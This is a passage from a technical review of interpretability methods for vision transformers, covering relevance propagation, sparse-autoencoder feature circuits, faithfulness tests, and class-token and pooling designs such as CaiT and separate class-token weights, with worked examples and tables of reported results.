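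Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The total has to stay the same in every layer:

$$\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = s \quad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

Here $s$ is the score to explain, and $R_j^{(\ell)}$ is the part of it that the method assigns to activation $j$ in layer $\ell$. Suppose one entry of the class token has a value of 8 and a relevance of 4. If the skip connection contributed 6 of the 8 and attention contributed 2, a proportional rule assigns a relevance of 3 to the skip connection and 1 to attention. Rollout would assign 2 to each, regardless of their contributions.

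*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) summarises how researchers adapted LRP to transformers. Chefer et al. combined relevance with attention gradients. The later AttnLRP method added rules for the steps inside a block. It approximates the softmax with a Taylor expansion, passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged, and divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product.

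Attention multiplies a weight by a value, so the last of these rules gives half the credit to what determined the weight and half to the value. Nothing in the network requires an equal split. Keeping the total score constant doesn't make the split right either, since a method that assigned the whole score to one corner pixel would also keep the total constant.

Gradient and relevance methods explain a single number, but an image embedding is a vector. Using them with DINOv2 therefore requires choosing a number, such as a probe's score for "dog" or the similarity to another photograph, and different choices give different maps. *HiLRP* applies its method to the losses of self-supervised models and to the similarity between an image and a caption in CLIP.

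Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP's embedding by layer, head and patch, which requires no rules for dividing credit. Each term is something the network added to the class token, and its dot product with a text vector measures its direct contribution. The split is the most direct of these methods for measuring how much of the embedding the last layer supplied. But it counts only direct effects and, unlike relevance propagation, doesn't trace a patch token's contents back to the pixels, so it can't show on its own which part of the photograph the information came from.

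### From regions to features

All these maps show where evidence came from but not what it was. If a map highlights the side of a freight car, the model may have used the wheels, the container or the graffiti. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, address this with sparse autoencoders. They trained them on every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2:

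$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The first step turns a token $x$ into a long list of features and keeps only the $k$ largest. The second step rebuilds the token from those features. Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers mostly represented colours and lines, and those in later layers represented objects and their parts. In every layer, people found features easier to interpret than single neurons, although features in the middle layers were often hard to name.

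Kim and colleagues then estimated how much a feature $u$ in one layer affects the class score $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0)$$

where $u_0$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of it raises a "Granny Smith" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the class score by 2, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Starting from the class score and working backwards, they kept the features with the strongest links to those already selected.

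For one photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the selected features in layers 0 to 5 were mainly about green colour. Features for round shapes appeared at layer 6 and for round fruits at layer 8. At layer 9, a single feature for Granny Smith apples combined colour and shape.

Kim and colleagues tested such selections by setting all other features to their medians and measuring how much of the class score remained. Averaged over selections of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images, the supervised model kept 94.1% of the score, DINOv2 85.1% and CLIP 82.3%, compared with 27–30% for randomly selected features. Without a correction for noisy gradients, the models kept only 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%.

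They also used the features to correct mistakes. In the supervised model, the "freight car" score for one image depended on features for a container, wheels and graffiti. For each of seven classes known to depend on a misleading cue like the graffiti, they removed the feature for that cue. The model's score for telling real examples from images that contained only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), and its ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. An attention map can't support this edit, because removing the highlighted region would remove the wheels along with the graffiti.

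The method doesn't show how information reaches the class token, because Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster but removes the distinction between class and patch tokens. A "dog" feature that is strong in layer 9 could be in the class token, in the patches over the dog or in the background. Keeping a separate total for the class token would show at which layer each feature reaches it.

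The autoencoder would also have to work well on the class token. An image has one class token and around 200 patch tokens, so an autoencoder trained on all of them can have a low average error and still represent the class token badly. Varma and colleagues had difficulty reconstructing register tokens, which suggests that this is a real risk.

### What faithfulness tests measure

Most tests of these methods remove parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, measures accuracy while removing the most important regions first, and again while removing the least important first. *DAVE* (2026) removes pixels starting with the least important and measures the probability of the target class.

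*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) scores a ranking of the 196 patches by setting them to zero one by one, once from the bottom of the ranking and once from the top. The score is the area under the bottom-first curve minus the area under the top-first curve. A random ranking should score about 0.

| Images | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
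| Pascal VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |

AGCAM and BiCAM use gradients, and BiCAM is the paper's own method. Rollout does worst on both datasets, but by a much larger margin on Pascal VOC. This is probably because rollout produces the same map for both classes, which matters less when a photograph has one main object.

The ranking of methods can change with the dataset. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested a very small vision transformer by deleting pixels from most to least important, so a lower score is better. Rollout scored 0.221 on one dataset. Grad-CAM, a gradient method designed for convolutional networks, scored 0.492, no better than the 0.480 of a random ranking. On MVTec, another inspection dataset, the last-layer map did worst and rollout somewhat better, but RISE beat both without using the network's internal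 values. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The paper suggests that the model's pretrained attention only partly matched what the model had learned to detect on MVTec.

Deletion tests have a deeper problem with robust models. If a model can recognise a dog from either its head or its body, hiding one doesn't change the output, so the test gives no credit to a map that correctly highlights both. Nishankar and colleagues report in *HiLRP* that scores of this type were indistinguishable from noise across their benchmark. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight networks and likewise found that a common faithfulness score hardly distinguished between the methods.

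*HiLRP* instead uses Shapley values, which handle this case better. They average the effect of adding a region over many combinations of the other regions. If the dog score is 1 whenever the head or the body is visible and 0 otherwise, adding the head raises the score by 1 when the body is hidden and by 0 when it is visible. The average is 0.5, and the body gets the same value.

Localisation tests cannot replace faithfulness tests. *HiLRP* reports that a fixed blob in the middle of the image, made without using the image, reaches the top of the scale on a common localisation test when objects are large and centred. Extending LRP carelessly to networks that merge patches or limit attention to windows made the relevance collapse to zero or grow several times too large, but the maps still marked the object well. By contrast, *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that rollout's maps were very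 stable under small changes to the image but located objects poorly.

Even a perfect deletion score would not show that a last-layer map correctly describes what the last layer does, because deleting pixels changes the input to every layer. If the class token collected the dog's features ten blocks before the end, deleting the dog would still lower the model's score for "dog", and a last-layer map that happened to highlight the dog would pass the test. Testing a claim about the last layer requires intervening in that layer.

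### Reading one image step by step

This example uses a photograph of a dog on a sofa, a large model whose classifier gives the photograph a high score for "dog", and a reference set of perhaps a thousand other photographs. The numbers below are invented, but each step uses measurements described above.

**Measure the skip and patch shares.** Record the terms that make up the class token after attention in the last block: the patches, any registers, the class token's attention to itself, and the skip connection. Apply the output matrix and any learned scaling that the model uses before it adds the terms together. Subtract each term's average over the reference set, so that a long vector common to all images doesn't count. Call the centred patch term $\tilde p$ and the centred total $\tilde o$. The patch share is

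$$\frac{\tilde p \cdot \tilde o}{\lVert \tilde o \rVert^2}$$

and the other shares follow the same formula. They always sum to 1, although a term that points against the total has a negative share. With a patch term of (1, 1) and a skip term of (7, 5), and the other terms at zero, the total is (8, 6). The patch share is 14/100 = 0.14, and the skip share is 0.86. Unlike the norms that Lappe and Giese compared, these shares take direction into account.

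CKA compares the patch-only output with the full output across a set of images, so calculating it over the reference set shows how the model behaves in general. For this photograph, we can compare its ten nearest neighbours in the reference set using full outputs with its ten nearest using patch-only outputs. If the two lists share eight images, the patches place the photograph much as the embedding does, but if they share only two, the patches place it quite differently.

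**You can split the dog score across layers** into the contributions of each block's attention and MLP, relative to the average image. For example, if the total is 10, attention in blocks 31 to 34 might supply 7 and attention in the last block 0.6. You can then plot each patch's signed contribution for the blocks that matter. Relevance propagation can give a second estimate that continues back to the pixels. Agreement between the two would be reassuring but not proof, because they share some assumptions.

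Suppose the 20 patches with the largest contributions cover the dog's head. To test whether they matter, we can replace their tokens with tokens from the same positions in other photographs. We avoid replacing them with zeros, which can disturb the network even where the content doesn't matter. We use several donor photographs because one might contain another dog. As a control, we replace 20 randomly chosen patches outside the head in the same way.

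| Replacement | Dog score |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Head patches, entering the last block | 9.7 |
| Head patches, entering block 31 | 4.0 |
| Random patches, entering block 31 | 9.5 |

In this example, the dog's head was important, and the model used the information in those patches from block 31 onwards. The last-layer map explains very little of the score, even if it highlights the head perfectly.

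Replacing tokens also changes their keys, and therefore the attention weights. Repeating the last-block test with the original attention weights and replacing only the values would show whether the content itself mattered. The replacement at block 31 has a wider effect because other patches also attend to the replaced tokens. This test shows that the score depends on these patches at that depth, but not that the class token attends to them directly.

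Other combinations of results support different claims:

| Result | What one can claim |
|---|---|
| Large patch share, similar neighbours, and replacing the highlighted patches in the last block lowers the score | Those patches supplied important information in the last layer, and the map helps to explain the score |
| Large patch share, but replacing the patches in the last block has little effect on the score | The last layer read the patches, but this score didn't need their specific content there |
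| Small patch share, and replacing the patches matters only at an earlier block | The embedding depends on those patches, but the last-layer map doesn't explain how |
| Large register share | The patch map covers only part of what attention collected, and the registers' sources need tracing through earlier layers |
| Replacing the patches matters, but their direct contributions are small | Their information probably reached the class token through other tokens |
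| Zeros lower the score, but plausible replacements don't | The model needs a normal token at that position, and there is no evidence that it needs this image's content |
| Random patches have the same effect as the highlighted ones | There is no evidence that the highlighted patches are special |

The patches' share of the class token's attention can vary widely between images, even in the same model, so a result for one photograph may not apply to another. A claim about the model therefore needs the same measurements on many images, including their average and spread.

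## Which designs keep local and global features in agreement?

The surest way to keep the image embedding in agreement with the final patch features is to compute it directly from them, by averaging or weighting the patch tokens after the last block. This doesn't guarantee that each patch token describes its own part of the image, because attention can spread global information over the patches first. For models with a class token, Lappe and Giese propose keeping the token out of the hidden layers, whereas Marouani and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose leaving it there and giving it some weights of its own. The latter models have better local features and classify almost as well as before, but nobody has measured whether their image embeddings agree better with their patches.

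### Keeping the class token out of the hidden layers

Lappe and Giese name three ways for global information to bypass the final patch features: storage in patch tokens, storage in registers, and the class token's skip connection. Adding registers prevents the first but introduces the second. They therefore argue that a model meant to satisfy the patch integration assumption should have no registers and no class token in its hidden layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they instead state the second condition as a class token without skip connections.

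These two versions aren't equivalent. A class token without skip connections could still preserve its state through the hidden layers by attending mostly to itself. If it enters just before the last block, it has no earlier summary to preserve. After attention it is (omitting the output matrix)

$$\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i \; + \; a_{\text{cls}} v_{\text{cls}} \; + \; z_0$$

where $z_0$ is its learned starting vector. Both $z_0$ and $v_{\text{cls}}$ are the same for every image. The weight $a_{\text{cls}}$ can vary, but in each head it only changes the length of a fixed vector. Nearly everything that distinguishes one image from another must therefore come through the patch term.

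The patch tokens could still store global information. Lappe and Giese acknowledge this and consider direct regularisation of the patch tokens the most promising remedy. Their example is *SINDER*, which fine-tunes the model so that patch tokens resemble their neighbours. This removed the high-norm tokens, and the model did well on dense tasks. But if every patch token contained the same global component, neighbours would already resemble each other, so such a loss wouldn't penalise the shared component. Gram anchoring might penalise it, since it keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint.

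### CaiT and late insertion

In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) had already tried late insertion for a different reason. They argued that a standard vision transformer gives the same weights two contradictory objectives, guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. Their architecture, CaiT, separates these objectives into two stages. In the first, the patch tokens exchange information without a class token. In the second, which typically has two layers, the class token attends to the patches and to itself, while the patch tokens stay unchanged.

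They tested the idea on DeiT Small, a supervised model with 12 blocks:

| Design | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token from the start | 79.9 |
| Class token inserted at layer 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0 |
| Class token inserted at layer 10 | 80.5 |
| Class token inserted at layer 11 | 80.3 |
| Average pooling, no class token | 80.3 |
| CaiT, 10 patch layers and 2 class layers | 80.3 |
| CaiT, 12 patch layers and 2 class layers | 80.8 |

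Inserting the class token late evidently does no harm in this model. The evidence for contradictory objectives is weaker, because if sharing weights were the main problem, removing the class token from the first eight layers should help noticeably, but it gained only 0.1 points. Touvron and colleagues call a difference of 0.13 points probably insignificant in another test, where they stopped the class token from attending to itself. That change also removes the $a_{\text{cls}} v_{\text{cls}}$ term above, with almost no loss in performance.

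Touvron and colleagues recommend two layers for the summary because using fewer brings the processing closer to a weighted average. They consider this a drawback, but the patch integration assumption describes a weighted average, so the most accurate design may be slightly harder to interpret.

CaiT's class token does keep a skip connection. After its two layers it is

$$z_0 + u_1 + m_1 + u_2 + m_2$$

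where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the attention updates and $m_1$ and $m_2$ come from the MLPs. In a standard model, each attention update reads the patch tokens at a different depth. In CaiT, both read the same frozen tokens, which are also the model's local features. The skip connection can therefore carry forward only what the class token has already taken from the final patch features.

The last-layer test is misleading for CaiT because the class token collects information in two layers. In attention maps from a very small CaiT model, Touvron and colleagues saw the first class layer focus on the object and the second more on the context. An output computed from $u_2$ alone might therefore arrange images quite differently from the full output. Lappe and Giese's CKA test would then show a disconnect, even though all the information came from the final patches. A fair test would need to include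 what the class token collected in both layers.

CaiT also changes how the local features are trained. Its class token attends to the final patch vectors, so a loss on the class token trains those vectors too, which does not happen in a standard model.

### How LayerNorm already separates the tokens

Marouani and colleagues also object to sharing weights between class and patch tokens, but they keep the class token in every block. They first measured, over 1,000 images, how similar class and patch tokens were before and after each operation. Attention and the MLP made the two more similar, while the LayerNorm before attention made them much less similar. In the original DINOv2 and the supervised DeiT-III, their average cosine similarity became negative. In DINOv2 variants with registers or an attention bias (explained below), it stayed close to zero. The similarity among patches remained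 positive and fell only slightly.

A LayerNorm that applies the same learned scale and shift to every token can still separate the class token from the patch tokens, because the two kinds tend to have their largest values in different dimensions. For example, a class token of (4, 3, 0) and a patch token of (4, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.64. If we leave out the mean subtraction and the division by the standard deviation, a learned scale that multiplies the first entry by 0.1 lowers the similarity to 0.02. A learned shift that then subtracts 1.5 from each of the other two entries gives (0.4, 1.5, −1.5) and (0.4, −1.5, 1.5), with a similarity of −0.93. Two patch tokens with their largest values in the same dimensions can stay similar through both steps.

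Marouani and colleagues infer that the network uses capacity to separate tokens that the architecture treats identically, and that separate weights would free this capacity for better features. The measurements show the separation but not whether it harms the features, so they trained models to test this.

### Separate weights for the class token

Marouani and colleagues give the class token its own weights in selected layers. The tokens still attend to one another, and the amount of computation stays the same. Their main experiments use a Large model trained from scratch with the DINOv2 method for 600,000 steps on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet.

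These models also have an attention bias, which adds learned biases to each head's keys and values. Adding the same bias to every key would shift all of a query's scores by the same amount, leaving the softmax unchanged. The bias is therefore presumably an extra key and value, like the constant that Jiang and colleagues gave OpenCLIP. It deals with high-norm tokens about as well as registers do, but can't store a description of the scene.

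In the table, "norms" means the LayerNorms and LayerScale, a learned multiplier for each dimension that Touvron and colleagues introduced along with CaiT. "QKV" means the maps that produce queries, keys and values. Segmentation is the average mIoU on ADE20K, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, and depth error is also averaged over three datasets.

| Separate weights for the class token | Extra parameters | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth error |
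|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Norms in all blocks | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Norms, and QKV in the first third | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Norms, and MLP in the first third | 22% | 85.1 | 65.2 | 1.189 |
| Norms, and all layers in the first third | 33% | 85.3 | 66.1 | 1.174 |
| QKV in the first third, shared norms | 8% | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |

Separate norms account for about half of the improvement, although they add hardly any parameters. Separate QKV weights add another point, but only 0.2 points if the norms remain shared. The version with 33% more parameters segments worse than the one with 8% more, so model size alone doesn't explain the gain.

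A version with fewer parameters uses the patch weights for the class token and adds a small learned correction to them. This gained 0.2 or 0.3 points over separate norms alone, depending on the size of the correction, with at most 1.35% more parameters.

Where in the network the class token gets its own weights also matters. With separate norms throughout, giving the class token its own weights in every layer of the first half produced a segmentation score of 65.7. Doing the same in the second half produced 64.5, no better than the original model and 1.1 points worse than separate norms alone. Marouani and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of token establish their shared representation early, so later separation has little effect. This would explain why later separation adds no gain, but not why it removes the gain from separate norms.

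The results give one score per configuration and don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so a half-point gap between two variants may be due to chance. The improvement over the original model is better supported, because it appears on all the segmentation and depth benchmarks and grows during training.

### Where the gains shrink

Marouani and colleagues applied the best configuration to other models. These are the average segmentation scores over the same three datasets, with an attention bias unless the row says otherwise:

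| Model | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 method, Base | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| DINOv2 method, Large | 64.5 | 66.6 |
| DINOv2 method, Huge | 66.1 | 66.6 |
| DINOv2 method, Large, registers instead of bias | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 method, Large, neither | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| DeiT-III, Base | 45.3 | 46.6 |

With the DINOv2 method, the gain is largest in the Large model, the size used to choose which layers to separate. Choosing the layers for each size might help the others. In the Huge model, object detection and one of the three depth scores got slightly worse.

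In the Large version of DeiT-III, separate weights considerably improved segmentation on Pascal VOC during the first half of training. Performance then fell sharply from a mid-training peak, with or without separate weights, and the decline erased most of their advantage. Marouani and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of a patch loss. Separate weights evidently can't replace a training signal for the local features.

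Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, tested the idea independently on a Small DINO model, which also has no patch loss. Separate weights raised segmentation scores on Pascal VOC from 42.8 to 46.2 and on ADE20K from 19.9 to 20.5, but lowered them on Cityscapes from 36.8 to 36.5.

Su's own method did better on all three datasets, at 48.8, 22.0 and 37.9, without separate weights. It replaces the softmax with entmax-1.5, which gives tokens with low scores a weight of exactly zero:

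$$a_i = \left[\frac{s_i - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2$$

Here $s_i$ is a token's attention score, negative values in the bracket count as zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold at which the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, while entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17, 0 and 0. A patch can still attend to any part of the image, but it no longer gives some weight to every token. Su tested one small model and hasn't yet checked how much the results vary between training runs.

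### Late insertion against separate weights

Marouani and colleagues also trained CaiT with the DINOv2 method. This is the nearest available test of Lappe and Giese's proposal against their own:

| Large model | ImageNet | ADE20K | Cityscapes | VOC | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.3 | 45.7 | 64.2 | 82.1 | 45.6 |
| CaiT | 84.0 | 43.5 | 63.7 | 80.8 | 43.1 |
| Separate weights | 85.3 | 47.3 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 46.8 |
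| Standard, attention bias | 85.4 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 82.2 | 46.0 |
| CaiT, attention bias | 85.2 | 45.3 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| Separate weights, attention bias | 85.2 | 48.4 | 67.4 | 84.0 | 48.2 |

Models with separate weights outperform CaiT on every dense task, and they tie with it on ImageNet when both have the attention bias. Without that bias, CaiT does worse than the standard model on every task. Once the bias is added, CaiT is only 0.2 points behind the standard model on ImageNet and does better on Cityscapes, detection and two of the three depth datasets.

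The attention bias raised CaiT's ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points and the standard model's by 0.1. A plausible reason is that the class token in a standard model also serves as a target for the patches' attention when they have no information to collect. CaiT removes this target from the hidden layers, and the attention bias supplies another. If so, CaiT's poor scores without the bias mostly result from the missing target, and are weak evidence about whether the class token should read the patches late.

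CaiT with an attention bias is also close to the model that Lappe and Giese call for, because it has no registers, no class token in the hidden layers, and a remedy for high-norm tokens. Its 0.2-point loss on ImageNet is a first estimate of the trade-off they left open, although it comes from a Large model. The loss could be greater at the size of DINOv2's giant model, where the class token is nearly finished before the last layer.

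None of these scores tests the patch integration assumption. Marouani and colleagues measured accuracy, dense performance and cosine similarity, but not whether the patches' contribution arranges images as the embedding does. Separate norms lower the cosine between class and patch tokens even further. The lower cosine isn't evidence of worse agreement, because the class token sums value vectors, and the value map can turn a patch token in any direction. Computing the patch-only CKA for the models in the table would show whether the assumption holds at this model size.

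### Pooling over the final patch tokens

Some current models get the embedding from pooling instead of a class token. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) notes that SigLIP 2, for example, has no class token and uses an attention pooling head.

Average pooling has an especially convenient property when a linear classifier follows it. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, writes the class scores as

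$$\Theta^\top \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b \; = \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\Theta^\top h_i + b\big)$$

where $h_i$ is a final patch token and $\Theta$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights. The image's score is exactly the average of the scores that the classifier would give each patch. Suppose three patches score 9, 0 and −3 for "dog" and 1, 3 and 5 for "sofa". The averages are 2 and 3, so the model answers "sofa", but the individual scores reveal strong evidence for a dog in the first patch.

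The scores show which patch token held the evidence, but the evidence may have come from another part of the image. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet with two transformers that use average pooling, Swin and MaxViT. In 89% and 90% of the images, at least one grid cell outside the object's bounding box was classified as the object. When Karjauv hid the object, this fell to 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. In three convolutional networks, the figure started lower, at 35–55%, and fell less, to 25–35%. An image counts even if it has only one such cell, so these percentages don't measure how much of the background was affected.

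Average pooling also gives every patch the same weight, which works badly for photographs where the object is small. *Keep It SimPool* (2023) replaces average pooling or the class token with attention at the end of the network. The paper reports better performance and attention maps that follow object boundaries, with both supervised and self-supervised training. Such a map accounts for more of the final embedding than the last-layer map of a standard class token does, because a skip connection adds the class token's previous state to its output, and a pooled embedding has no previous state. Giving some patches more weight can also affect the patch tokens themselves, as it did in Shi and colleagues' model.

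### Class scores from patches alone

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, use weighted pooling to make medical image classification easier to check. A small network gives each final patch token $e_i$ a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$. The score for class $c$ is then

$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_c^\top e_i$$

so each patch has an exact contribution, which can be negative and differs between classes. An additional loss on the entropy of the weights encourages the model to rely on only a few patches. The paper reports strong classification performance on several kinds of medical image.

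Although the classifier does not use the class token, the token remains in the network during image processing. It can therefore still act as a register and pass information to the patches.

Attention mixes information from different patches, so Zhang and colleagues use a second network to try to trace the evidence back to the input. This network takes a patch's token from the start and end of the main network, estimates what the final token gained from its context, and compares that estimate with every input patch. The most similar patches count as the sources of what the token gained.

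However, the training may bias the answer, because one loss pulls the estimate towards the input token of the same patch to make it comparable with input patches. This favours the patch's own location, which is what the method should be checking. The method also traces the patches with the largest weights $\alpha_i$, which aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an approximate attribution, not a recovery of causes.

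### The cost of strictly local patches

Switching off attention would guarantee both agreement and locality. Each patch token would depend only on its own patch, and with average pooling the image's score would be the average of scores computed separately for each patch. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a very small vision transformer this way on 100 ImageNet classes. It reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the same architecture with attention.

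Murphy also trained models with limited communication between patches. Each attention head wrote its updates through a noisy channel, and the training loss penalized the information that passed through. Allowing about one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1–2 points, and one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. A little communication therefore recovers a good part of the lost accuracy.

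It also makes the patches agree with one another. To count how many classes they vote for, Murphy uses

$$\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of patches that vote for class $c$. If half vote for "dog" and half for "sofa", the result is 2. Without attention it often exceeded 50 for a single image, and it fell steadily as the model allowed more communication.

When patches vote independently, each vote is easy to trace, but a patch of brown fur may look the same on a dog and on a cushion. Su's measurements in DINO suggest that dense tasks also need context. The patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box more often in early layers than in late ones, but early-layer features gave much worse segmentation.
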